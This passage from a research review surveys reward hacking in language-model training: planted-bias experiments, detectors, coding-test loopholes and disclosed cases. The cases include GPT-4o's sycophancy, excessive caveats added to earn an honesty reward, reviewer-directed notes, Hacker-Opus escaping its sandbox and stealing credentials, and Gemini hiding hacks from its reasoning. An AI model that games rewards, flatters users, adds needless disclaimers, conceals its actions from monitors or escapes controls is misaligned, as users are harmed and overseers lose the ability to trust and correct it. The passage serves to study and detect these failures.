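The clean reward also comes from an LLM, so it can be wrong. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean reward by 0.095 on average. If the policy exploits a weakness that the rubric judge already had, both curves rise, so CHERRL can date only the exploitation of the planted bias.

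### Two signals and twelve dates

The first signal is the average gap at each training step, over the $N_t$ answers sampled at that step:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\bigl(J_{\text{biased}}(t,i) - J_{\text{unbiased}}(t,i)\bigr)$$

The two rewards differ only by the bonus, so the rubric judge's errors cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The gap between them is the size of the bonus, $\alpha$, times the share of answers that earn it. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earn the bonus.

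The second signal is prevalence, the percentage of high-scoring answers (those with a learned reward of at least 0.99) that contain the shortcut. The researchers use fixed text patterns, not the judge, to identify answers that contain it. They ignore prevalence at any step with fewer than 20 high-scoring answers.

The gap and prevalence signals are each smoothed by averaging over five steps, from two before to two after. Three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four prevalence thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%) give 12 pairs. For each pair, the candidate onset is the first step at which both smoothed signals reach their thresholds. The reference onset is the most common of the 12 candidates, or the earliest of them if there is a tie.

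Prevalence alone could give too early a date, because the bonus lifts answers into the high-scoring group. An answer with the bonus needs a clean reward of only 0.49 to qualify, while one without it needs 0.99. Suppose 10% of answers contain the shortcut and that, whether or not they contain it, half of answers have a clean reward of at least 0.49 and 15% have one of at least 0.99. The shortcut then appears in 27% of high-scoring answers, but those answers contribute only 0.025 to the gap, which is at most 0.05 overall. In the VerInstruct run with the format bias, prevalence passed 20% around step 171, but the earliest of the 12 dates is step 301, apparently because the gap was still too small before then.

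The gap alone has a different weakness, because it includes both bonuses on poor answers that training may be discouraging and the bonus judge's mistakes. The prevalence check confirms that the shortcut is present in answers with high rewards.

Neither signal requires the clean reward to stop rising, so the onset can come before the true score peaks. As a check, five of the researchers labeled the shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 answers without seeing the training steps. Pairs of labelers chose the same label 85% of the time. This agreement is good evidence that people can recognize the shortcuts, but it doesn't test whether the calculated dates are right.

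### Onsets from step 68 to step 478

The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs.

| Prompts and bias | Onset | Range of the 12 dates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
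| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often a shortcut appeared in good answers (those with a clean reward above 0.5) and in worse ones during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the shortcut was more common in good answers. The self-praise shortcut was much more common in worse answers, and the policy adopted it last. According to the researchers, ordinary training on the task also reinforces a shortcut that accompanies good answers, so the policy finds it sooner.

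The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is -0.83, but with only six runs, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The paper states that the relationship also holds for other bonus sizes, but this is not true of its results for bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With a bonus of 0.3, the HealthBench lexical bias had an odds ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133, while the VerInstruct format bias had a higher odds ratio, 0.88, and a later onset, at step 316. The order was also reversed with a bonus of 1.0.

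No exploitation appeared with the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, where the learned and clean rewards stayed close. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to discover in time, but they did not train longer to check. In both runs, an error worth half the full rubric score caused no visible harm.

### Why a shortcut spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less frequent. The goal is to find out why harmful traits became common, not just when they began, so that developers can address the cause.

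*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the question with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. In a simple version, training changes each output's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average. The share of outputs with a trait then changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and the reward. For a shortcut in CHERRL with share $p$, this gives

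$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \mathrm{Cov}(b, J_{\text{biased}}) = p(1-p)(\alpha + d)$$

where $d$ is the average clean reward of answers with the shortcut minus that of answers without it. If no answer has the shortcut, $p$ is 0 and it can't spread. If $\alpha$ is 0 but $d$ is positive, the trait spreads because it accompanies good answers, even though the reward doesn't target it. Such a trait is called a hitchhiker.

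This simple model suggests that the time a shortcut takes to spread could depend more on how rare it is at the start than on its association with good answers. With a bonus of 0.5, a shortcut that lowers the clean reward by 0.1 takes 25% longer to spread than a neutral one. A shortcut that starts at 0.01% of answers takes about 2.4 times as long to reach 20% as one that starts at 1%. In practice the delay may be longer, because training can't reinforce a shortcut until it appears in a sampled answer.

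The model also predicts that shortcuts spread faster with a larger bonus, but CHERRL only partly confirms this. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the HealthBench lexical onset from step 133 to step 70. In the VerInstruct format runs, the onset moved from step 316 to step 262, but prevalence reached 20% at about step 170 and 30% at about step 311 regardless of the bonus. If the gap thresholds stayed the same, the earlier onset may reflect only the criterion, because a larger bonus produces a larger gap from the same number of shortcuts.

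The format bias probably spread slowly because the format was hard for the policy to produce. When explicitly asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66% of the time for format and at least 95% of the time for the others.

### Losses on the task and on a general benchmark

The researchers tested the final models on benchmarks for the models' training task and on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares answers to general prompts. IFBench measures instruction following.

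| Planted bias | IFBench, after VerInstruct | Arena-Hard, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench | Arena-Hard, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| None | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Lexical | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | no exploitation | no exploitation |
| Tone | no exploitation | no exploitation | 43.2 | 10.7 |

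Every exploited run scored lower on its own task than a run trained without a planted bias. Two of the HealthBench runs lost most of the improvement to exploitation but still ended slightly above the starting model.

Arena-Hard scores barely changed in several exploited runs. After training with the self-praise bias on VerInstruct, the model had lost 8 points on IFBench, while its Arena-Hard score had gone from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the LLM that grades Arena-Hard also favors the shortcuts. The starting scores were also low, leaving little room for a decline.

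### Finding the onset without the clean reward

A developer with a real reward model has no planted bias to track. To imitate this, the researchers gave detectors the prompts, answers, rubrics and learned rewards from the six exploited runs, but not the clean reward or the bonuses.

The paper's own detector is an LLM agent that can read answers from any step and run its own calculations. The best version missed the reference onsets by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, though the agent's date for that run was still within the range of the 12 candidate dates. A general coding agent using the same model had a total error of 198 steps, so the detector's smaller error came from its design rather than a stronger model.

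Two simpler monitors each missed three of the six runs, all on HealthBench. They read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the policy's written reasoning, and judged each step separately. Giving one of them the learned reward did not help.

Comparing early and late checkpoints helps because a single answer may look normal. For example, one answer ending in "feel free to ask" isn't suspicious, but a jump in how often the phrase appears is. In successful runs, the agent first sampled from the whole run, picked a possible shortcut, counted how often it appeared at several steps, and then searched more closely where the count rose. In an exploratory run with another model, the agent mainly compared the first and last checkpoints. It recognized the exploitation in the "empower" run but dated its start to step 631, the final checkpoint, instead of step 116.

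The comparison with the simple monitors is somewhat uneven because the agent used about 17 times as many tokens. The test also left out the two runs without exploitation, so it gives no false-alarm rate. And the agent could look back over a finished run, which is easier than raising an alarm during training.

### Gradients as an earlier signal

Text comparisons work less well if a policy cheats while writing plausible reasoning. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, looked for differences in the policy's internal computations instead. For each answer, they calculated how a small set of added parameters would have to change to make that answer more probable. They compressed each result into a short vector, or "fingerprint", and sorted these into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, then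 inspected 16 typical answers from each cluster to decide which cluster contained the cheating.

In one test, math prompts contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. An answer counted as cheating if it was right with the correct ID but wrong when the researchers changed the ID. The fingerprints detected cheating from the earliest checkpoints tested, before cheating became dominant around step 20. Two other methods performed much worse at that stage. One was based on reading the reasoning, and the other on cutting it short to see whether the model already had the answer.

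Fingerprints became less accurate once more than 90% of answers involved cheating, because the clustering method tends to make groups of similar size. They are therefore most useful near the onset of exploitation. The rewards in these experiments came from checking answers, so the results don't show how well the method would detect exploitation of a reward model.

### Coding runs with a loophole in the tests

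CHERRL's dates come from one main run per combination, so they don't show how much the onset varies by chance. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 coding runs for *SimHack*, using 33 training recipes (combinations of starting model, prompt order and training settings). The reward comes from program tests with a deliberate loophole, not from a reward model, so these runs are only indirect evidence about learned rewards.

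The policies, Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, solved LeetCode programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and code that passed either the full tests or a weaker check earned 3 more. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a `run_tests()` function without showing it, and a policy could pass the weaker check by writing its own version of that function. In the other runs, the weaker check used only the examples in the prompt, so a policy could pass by memorizing their answers.

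Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs cheat. This is later than onset in CHERRL, whose gap thresholds correspond to cheating in only 16% to 24% of outputs, so the dates are not comparable. Deng and colleagues also count a correct program with a rigged `run_tests()` as cheating, so the cheating rate can rise without an equal fall in working code.

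Onset varied considerably between repeated runs of the same recipe. For eight recipes with ten runs each, the researchers repeatedly used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The average error was 24%, and for one recipe it was 45%. A single run is therefore weak evidence about when a recipe will lead to widespread cheating.

The starting rate of cheating did not reliably predict the onset either. One policy cheated more than another before training but took much longer to reach the threshold. Part of the reason may be that cheating is reinforced less when honest solutions also earn reward. These runs used GRPO, which here calculated each output's advantage by subtracting its group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of 16 outputs cheats successfully and all 16 compile. If the other 15 are wrong, the cheating output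 has an advantage of +3.9. If 11 of the others are correct, its advantage is only +0.6, and if all 15 are correct, it is zero. Cheating that starts at the same rate can therefore spread quickly on hard problems and slowly on easy ones.

Several training choices moved the onset:

- Sampling more outputs per prompt could bring it forward, probably because the policy discovers rare cheating sooner. If 1% of outputs cheat, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance.
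- Putting easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard problems, where honest solutions are rare, until late in training.
- Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, also shifted the onset.

To compare recipes without running them all, the researchers built a simulator that tracks the chance of a correct, cheating or other output on each problem. It learns from real runs how a reward for an output on one problem changes behavior on the others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median onset for eight recipes with the larger model, with an average error of 11%. These predictions were more accurate than estimates from five real runs of each recipe, partly because the simulator can average over 100 simulated runs.

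The researchers also used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. In real training, exploitation began 97% later on average with these than with four standard orders, and the share of correct, honest programs before it began was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The simulator was fitted and tested on the same pool of problems, and it needs every output to be labeled as cheating or not. Program tests can supply those labels when the loophole is known, but a developer with an ordinary reward model usually doesn't know in advance which errors to look for.

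## Divergence in production training at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Divergence is harder to identify when companies train general-purpose assistants, because nobody planted the errors in the rewards and no single true score covers everything the companies want from the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each disclosed a case in which a model earned reward in an unintended way, and in each case the clearest signs were in the model's text. OpenAI and Anthropic published no curves for these runs. Google's figures compare only the start and end of training, and come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

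### The GPT-4o update that users liked, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27, changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

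OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This data is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in the blog post *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

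Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on the primary reward and gains 2 points on user feedback. If feedback has weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, flattery changes the total by

$$2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$$

so it pays only when $w$ is above one third. Starting from a weight of 0.10, a change that adds 0.15 is safe, and so is a second change of the same size on its own. Both together bring the weight to 0.40, and training begins to favor flattery. The real update was messier, since it also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report the most direct test, which would be to repeat the training without the feedback reward.

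OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the test overlapped with the new reward. A policy that learned to win approval would do well on both. Testing more users would only have measured their approval more precisely. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people approved of wrong answers because they missed the errors, whereas ChatGPT users could see the flattery and still seemed to like the model.

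Some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch warned that the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not explicitly included sycophancy in their testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no deployment test for it. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

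The testers had noticed something in the text that no metric measured, but their remarks were vague. OpenAI has not published how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they have doubts about most updates, this warning would have been hard to act on.

OpenAI has since committed to treating problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It is also adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and plans an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models early.

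These changes apply to releases, not training runs. OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, the A/B results or the level of sycophancy at successive checkpoints. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the sycophancy grew slowly or suddenly, or whether an earlier checkpoint would have been good enough to release.

### Three days of training undone, February 2026

Anthropic acted during training instead of after release. In February 2026, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. It disclosed this six months later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company trains its models in many "environments", each combining a task with the tools and scoring for it. Two recurring patterns in the model's outputs led to the decision to discard the training.

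In one case, the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, and Anthropic thinks the habit spread from those to tasks that didn't. If automatic tests scored some of those other tasks, the notes earned no reward there. They would not have affected the learned reward or the true score, so finding them would have required a person to read the outputs or a program to search them.

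The other habit was adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Honest answers often contain caveats, so a scorer that rewards them may also reward unnecessary ones. On a plot, the honesty reward would have risen, just as it would have if the model had become more honest. Safety disclaimers increased in a similar way in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs.

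Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again. Changing the environments alone might have left the habits in place. By the Price equation, training does not tend to remove notes to a reviewer once they neither raise nor lower the reward. Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes them at once, but also loses the useful learning from those three days.

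The post gives no figures for how many outputs contained the notes, how long the model had been writing them before anyone noticed, or how its scores changed after the rollback. It also doesn't explain how Anthropic chose the checkpoint. One way would be to count the notes in outputs from successive checkpoints and choose the last checkpoint before the count rose, much as the CHERRL detector estimated when shortcuts began.

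*Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's published evaluations, includes tests of finished models on coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement may have little to do with the rollback.

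Anthropic was slower to detect reward exploitation in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and found it only late in training. A developer who finds this behavior late has to discard more training to remove it, or else release the model with it. Since that model, Anthropic has been building tools to monitor for such behavior, which have grown from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

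### The April freeze

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month, rebuilt the software that runs them, and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. Each flagged environment had to be fixed before it could return to training.

That figure includes broken tasks and configuration errors as well as environments where the policy could cheat, so the share with exploitable rewards was smaller by an unknown amount. It is also a share of environments, and Anthropic did not disclose how much of the training took place in the flagged ones. On the other hand, some faulty environments escaped detection, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitor's correct warnings as false positives. OpenAI's managers had similarly overruled their human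 testers. In both cases, the process failed when people had to decide whether to believe a warning.

### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

To find out what might happen without such checks, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic deliberately trained a large model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on faulty environments. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they chose 80 real environments that a model had exploited in an earlier training run or that reviewers had found to be exploitable.

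Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, and then did worse things in simulated tests. It broke out of its sandbox (the isolated system it was supposed to stay in), stole credentials, and attacked other organizations' simulated systems to get the answers to its test. It would also interfere with the calculation of its own reward, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when that would score well with a grader. Before this training, the same model never carried out an unauthorized attack in these tests. Comparing the model before and after this training gives better evidence than comparing it with Anthropic's released models, which differ from it in other ways besides their exposure to faulty environments.

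The experiment is an extreme case because every environment was exploitable. Qi and colleagues consider it a plausible stand-in for a training run without serious efforts at prevention. But a production mix would normally include many sound environments, and they did not report how the effect depends on the proportion of exploitable ones. Anthropic also found that alignment training can substantially reduce such behavior.

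Ordinary alignment tests hardly revealed the change. The model appeared aligned in situations without a clear grader, or where misbehavior would not earn a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task. An average over many ordinary situations could therefore have looked good. But when the model did misbehave, its written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader or getting a high score. Developers can rely on that kind of evidence only if the reasoning remains an accurate record of what the model is doing.

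### A penalty on written reasoning, October 2026

Google described how training can spoil this record. In one run, it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

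During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who tracked only the hacking-related terms would have recorded a large improvement.

These percentages have different bases, so counts are easier to compare. If the total number of hacks rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end.

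| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, unmentioned hacks quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%, much less than the 61% fall in hacking-related terms. The model may have discussed each hack more briefly, or the terms may have disappeared from reasoning that involved no hack. Either way, counting these terms had become a poor way to estimate the number of hacks.

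Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns an average reward of 0.2, a shortcut earns 1, and the penalty for reasoning openly about the shortcut is 0.9. A shortcut that the model discusses openly then earns 0.1, less than an honest attempt, but one that it takes without mentioning it still earns 1. Training can therefore push the model towards either honest attempts or unmentioned shortcuts, and the unmentioned shortcuts earn more.

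In a comparable run where the reward process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in hacking, since policies often learn to exploit a faulty reward without any such pressure. Each measure has only a start and an end value, so it is unclear whether the silent hacks began to spread early in training or only after the open ones had started to lower the reward.

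### Keeping a diagnostic out of training

A measure is held out only while the reward does not depend on it. Before the penalty, training had not directly shaped the model's reasoning, so the reasoning could be used as evidence about the model's behavior. Once the reasoning affected the reward, training optimized it too, and a fall in suspicious words could mean either less cheating or better concealment. Google could still detect the problem because it had a second measure, based on the solutions themselves.

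Anthropic had a similar accident to Google's. While overhauling its environments, it found that configuration errors had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's reasoning. It traced the problem to several such errors and has since added technical safeguards. A developer who uses written reasoning as a diagnostic therefore has to check both the reward process's intended inputs and the inputs it actually receives.

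Training may put pressure on a model's reasoning even if the developer never grades it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an open-model replication of earlier Anthropic experiments, found that models trained with a KL penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. If the penalty covered the reasoning, a likely explanation is that the starting model rarely wrote about cheating. Reasoning openly about cheating would then have moved the policy further from the starting model, and so reduced its reward more, than giving an innocent-sounding account.

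Monitors that intervene create the same problem. In summer 2026, Anthropic built a classifier for its security evaluations that blocks a model's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. If a policy loses reward in training whenever the classifier stops it, it could learn to escape in ways the classifier misses. Anthropic therefore modified the version it uses in training to avoid encouraging evasion, but has not described the changes.

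Using a diagnostic to choose a checkpoint, as Anthropic did in February, is safer than using it as a reward. Choosing among a few dozen checkpoints is more like best-of-n with a small n, whereas a penalty based on the diagnostic affects the policy at every update. Selection still favors checkpoints whose bad habits the diagnostic misses, and the risk grows if a developer keeps rolling back and retraining until the diagnostic shows no problems.

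## Rules for when to stop a run

Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint after finding bad habits in its model's text. A stopping rule sets the measurement and threshold for such a decision before the run starts. The rules below differ most in whether they need a true score during training.

| Rule | Stop when | Needed during the run |
|---|---|---|
| KL budget | KL distance reaches a fixed limit | starting policy's probabilities |
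| Held-out peak | the true score sets no new high for a set period | true score at each checkpoint |
| Reward plateau | learned reward stops rising | nothing extra |
| Angle rule | learned reward gained per unit of movement falls too low | a bound on how wrong the reward is |
| Ensemble disagreement | several reward models diverge | extra reward models |
| Internal outliers | outputs look unusual inside a reward model | a specially trained reward model |
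| Stress tests | harmless or harmful edits move the score the wrong way | edited copies of outputs |

### What a badly timed stop costs

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning puts a price on stopping at the wrong time. Let $d^*$ be the value of $d$, the square root of KL distance, at which the true score peaks. At the peak $a = b(1+\log d^*)$, so a run that stops at $d = x\,d^*$ keeps this share of the peak gain:

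$$\frac{R_{\text{RL}}(x\,d^*)}{R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)} = x\,(1-\log x)$$

For best-of-n, the same substitution gives $x(2-x)$.

| Stopping point, as a multiple of $d^*$ | Multiple of the best KL distance | Gain kept, reinforcement learning | Gain kept, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1.41 | 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% | 0% |

Without a KL penalty, $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so stopping at twice $d^*$ means training for about twice as long as was useful.

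Overshooting the peak loses more of the gain in true score than undershooting it by the same factor, so a developer who is unsure where the peak is should stop before the estimated peak. Suppose the true peak is equally likely to be at half or double the estimated $d$. Stopping at the estimate keeps 73% of the peak gain on average, while stopping at two thirds of the estimate keeps 82%.

These loss estimates come from smooth curves in gold-model experiments, and real declines can be much steeper. They also assume that the developer keeps the last checkpoint. If the developer saves earlier checkpoints too, running too long wastes only compute, provided they can tell afterwards which checkpoint was best.

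### A fixed KL budget

A KL budget has to be based on earlier runs in which the true score was measured. In Gao and colleagues' data, the KL at which the true score peaked depended on the size of the reward model but hardly on the size of the policy, so a budget may carry over to a new policy but not to a new reward model.

A KL budget is valid only for the estimator it was set with. The plain average of log-probability differences is noisy and can be negative on a finite sample. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* instead averages half the squared difference. The two estimates are similar when the policy has barely moved, but if every output has a log-probability difference of 10, the first gives 10 nats and the second gives 50.

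In the same paper, with 25% of the preference labels deliberately wrong, a single reward model needed a KL penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and that weight significantly lowered the final true score. With an ensemble of reward models and a more cautious objective, a weight of 0.01 was enough.

A KL budget also doesn't measure what the policy has learned. In *Better Call Reward*, the legal policy's accuracy fell sharply while its KL distance was still tiny, so any ordinary budget would have let the run continue.

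### The peak of a held-out score

A more direct rule is to measure the true score at each checkpoint, stop after a fixed number of evaluations without a new best, and keep the best-scoring checkpoint. Machine learning engineers call that number "patience" and have long used this rule against overfitting.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge medical run, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200. A rule that stops training after 150 steps without a new high would have ended the run at step 350 and returned the checkpoint from step 200. In the strong-judge run, where the score was still rising at step 350, the same rule would have let training continue.

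Noise can end a good run too early. Suppose the true score rises by 1 point per checkpoint, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 3 points. After ten checkpoints, there is about a 19% chance that none of the next three beats the best measurement so far. For the next five, the chance is about 5%. Waiting longer before stopping uses more compute but doesn't reduce quality, because the best checkpoint is already saved.

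The wait before stopping a run also has to be longer than temporary dips, such as those of the Atari agents whose reward model kept receiving new labels. There is no general way to know how long a dip will last, so earlier runs of the same kind are useful evidence.

A stopping rule based on the true score is only as reliable as the measure used for that score. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, human approval rose while correctness did not improve, so a developer using approval as the true score would have seen no reason to stop.

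### The best of many noisy checkpoints

The highest measured score in a run tends to be higher than that checkpoint's true score, because picking the highest score favors lucky measurements. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 60%, and the developer measures each on its own 300 prompts. The standard error is 2.8 points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the highest measured win rate will be about 65.3% on average. The next measurement will probably be near 60%, so the plot will show a drop of about 5 points even though the true win rate hasn't changed.

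If the checkpoints do differ, part of the lead is real. Suppose their true win rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The true rates then have a variance of 4 and the measurement errors have a variance of 8, so only a third (4/12) of the winner's apparent lead is real. This is the same regression to the mean that affects a noisy reward. The winner will appear to lead the average by about 6.5 points, but its true lead will be about 2.2.

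A second held-out set corrects the estimate. The developer picks the checkpoint using the first set, then measures it on 300 new prompts. Its expected score there equals its true win rate because the new prompts played no part in the choice. To check whether quality fell later in the run, the developer also measures the last checkpoint on the new prompts and compares the two scores.

Testing on the second set of prompts doesn't improve the choice of checkpoint, and it corrects the overstated score only if the developer doesn't also use that set to choose. Someone who tests three equally good finalists on the new prompts and reports the highest score will again overstate the checkpoint's true score, by about 2.4 points in this example. Averaging the scores of neighboring checkpoints before picking the peak, or fitting a curve through all the scores, does improve the choice because it depends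 less on a single lucky score.

The bias from selection is smaller when all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, because the error they share can't decide which one wins.

### A plateau in learned reward

Many developers have no true score at each checkpoint, and the easiest alternative is the learned-reward curve. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) introduced a training method that repeatedly fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n answers. They trained policies against two small reward models, using both this method and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They used a larger reward model as the true score.

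With both methods, the true score rose and then fell. It typically dropped once the learned reward had leveled off or was rising much more slowly, so the researchers advised stopping early. The decline was large with a 124-million-parameter reward model and much smaller with a 1.3-billion-parameter one.

This advice comes from inspecting a few curves, and the researchers did not test a threshold. Elsewhere in the paper, they treated a run as finished when its reward stayed near a fixed level for three consecutive iterations, which took 10 to 18 iterations in all. But they used that criterion to compare training times, and stopping then may be too late to prevent a decline.

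Stopping when the learned reward plateaus would have been too late in *Rubric Dropout* and in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge runs, where the learned reward kept climbing after the true score had stopped improving. A plateau can also be harmless, since the policy may have learned all it can from the reward.

Dong and colleagues found a more specific warning sign, a quick drop in the diversity of the answers selected for training. An early reward model had mistakenly given higher rewards to answers with emoji and the "#" sign, and the policy soon added both at random to its answers. The researchers noticed the problem because of the drop in diversity, and fixed it by cleaning or deleting the affected answers. Simple text statistics like this one are easy to plot next to the reward.

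### A stopping rule with a proof

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that resembles the plateau rule but comes with a guarantee. The rule stops training when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below a threshold.

Their argument represents each policy as a point whose coordinates, written $\eta$, are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Any reward function therefore corresponds to a fixed direction in this space, and policies further in that direction earn more of that reward. The set of all possible policies forms a solid shape with flat faces.

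Training that starts inside the shape first moves straight in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward if the directions of the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path reaches a face of the shape, it has to turn and follow that face. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward.

Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the two rewards, and $\varphi$ the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy is now moving. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of $\theta + \varphi$ from the direction of movement. Movement lowers the true reward if that total exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The proxy gain per unit of movement is proportional to $\cos\varphi$, so the rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

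$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector, counting only the part that the policy can affect. If $\theta$ is 10 degrees, training stops when the rate of gain falls below 17% of its maximum. At 30 degrees the threshold is 50%, and at 60 degrees it is 87%. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, but its corollary gives the version above.)

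In an invented example, a policy has two coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and starts at (0.5, 0.5). The proxy direction is (1, 0.5) and the true direction is (1, -0.5), about 53 degrees apart. Training first moves the policy to (1, 0.75), which raises the true reward by 0.375. The first coordinate can't go any higher, so training then raises only the second, to 1, and the true reward falls by 0.125. The rule stops the run at (1, 0.75), because the rate of proxy gain drops there from 1.12 to 0.5, below the threshold of 0.89.

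But if the proxy had been exactly right, the second stage would have added 0.125, and stopping would have forfeited a sixth of the total gain. A developer who knows only that the angle is at most 53 degrees can't tell these cases apart. The rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, but it can lose some of the available gain when the proxy is more accurate.

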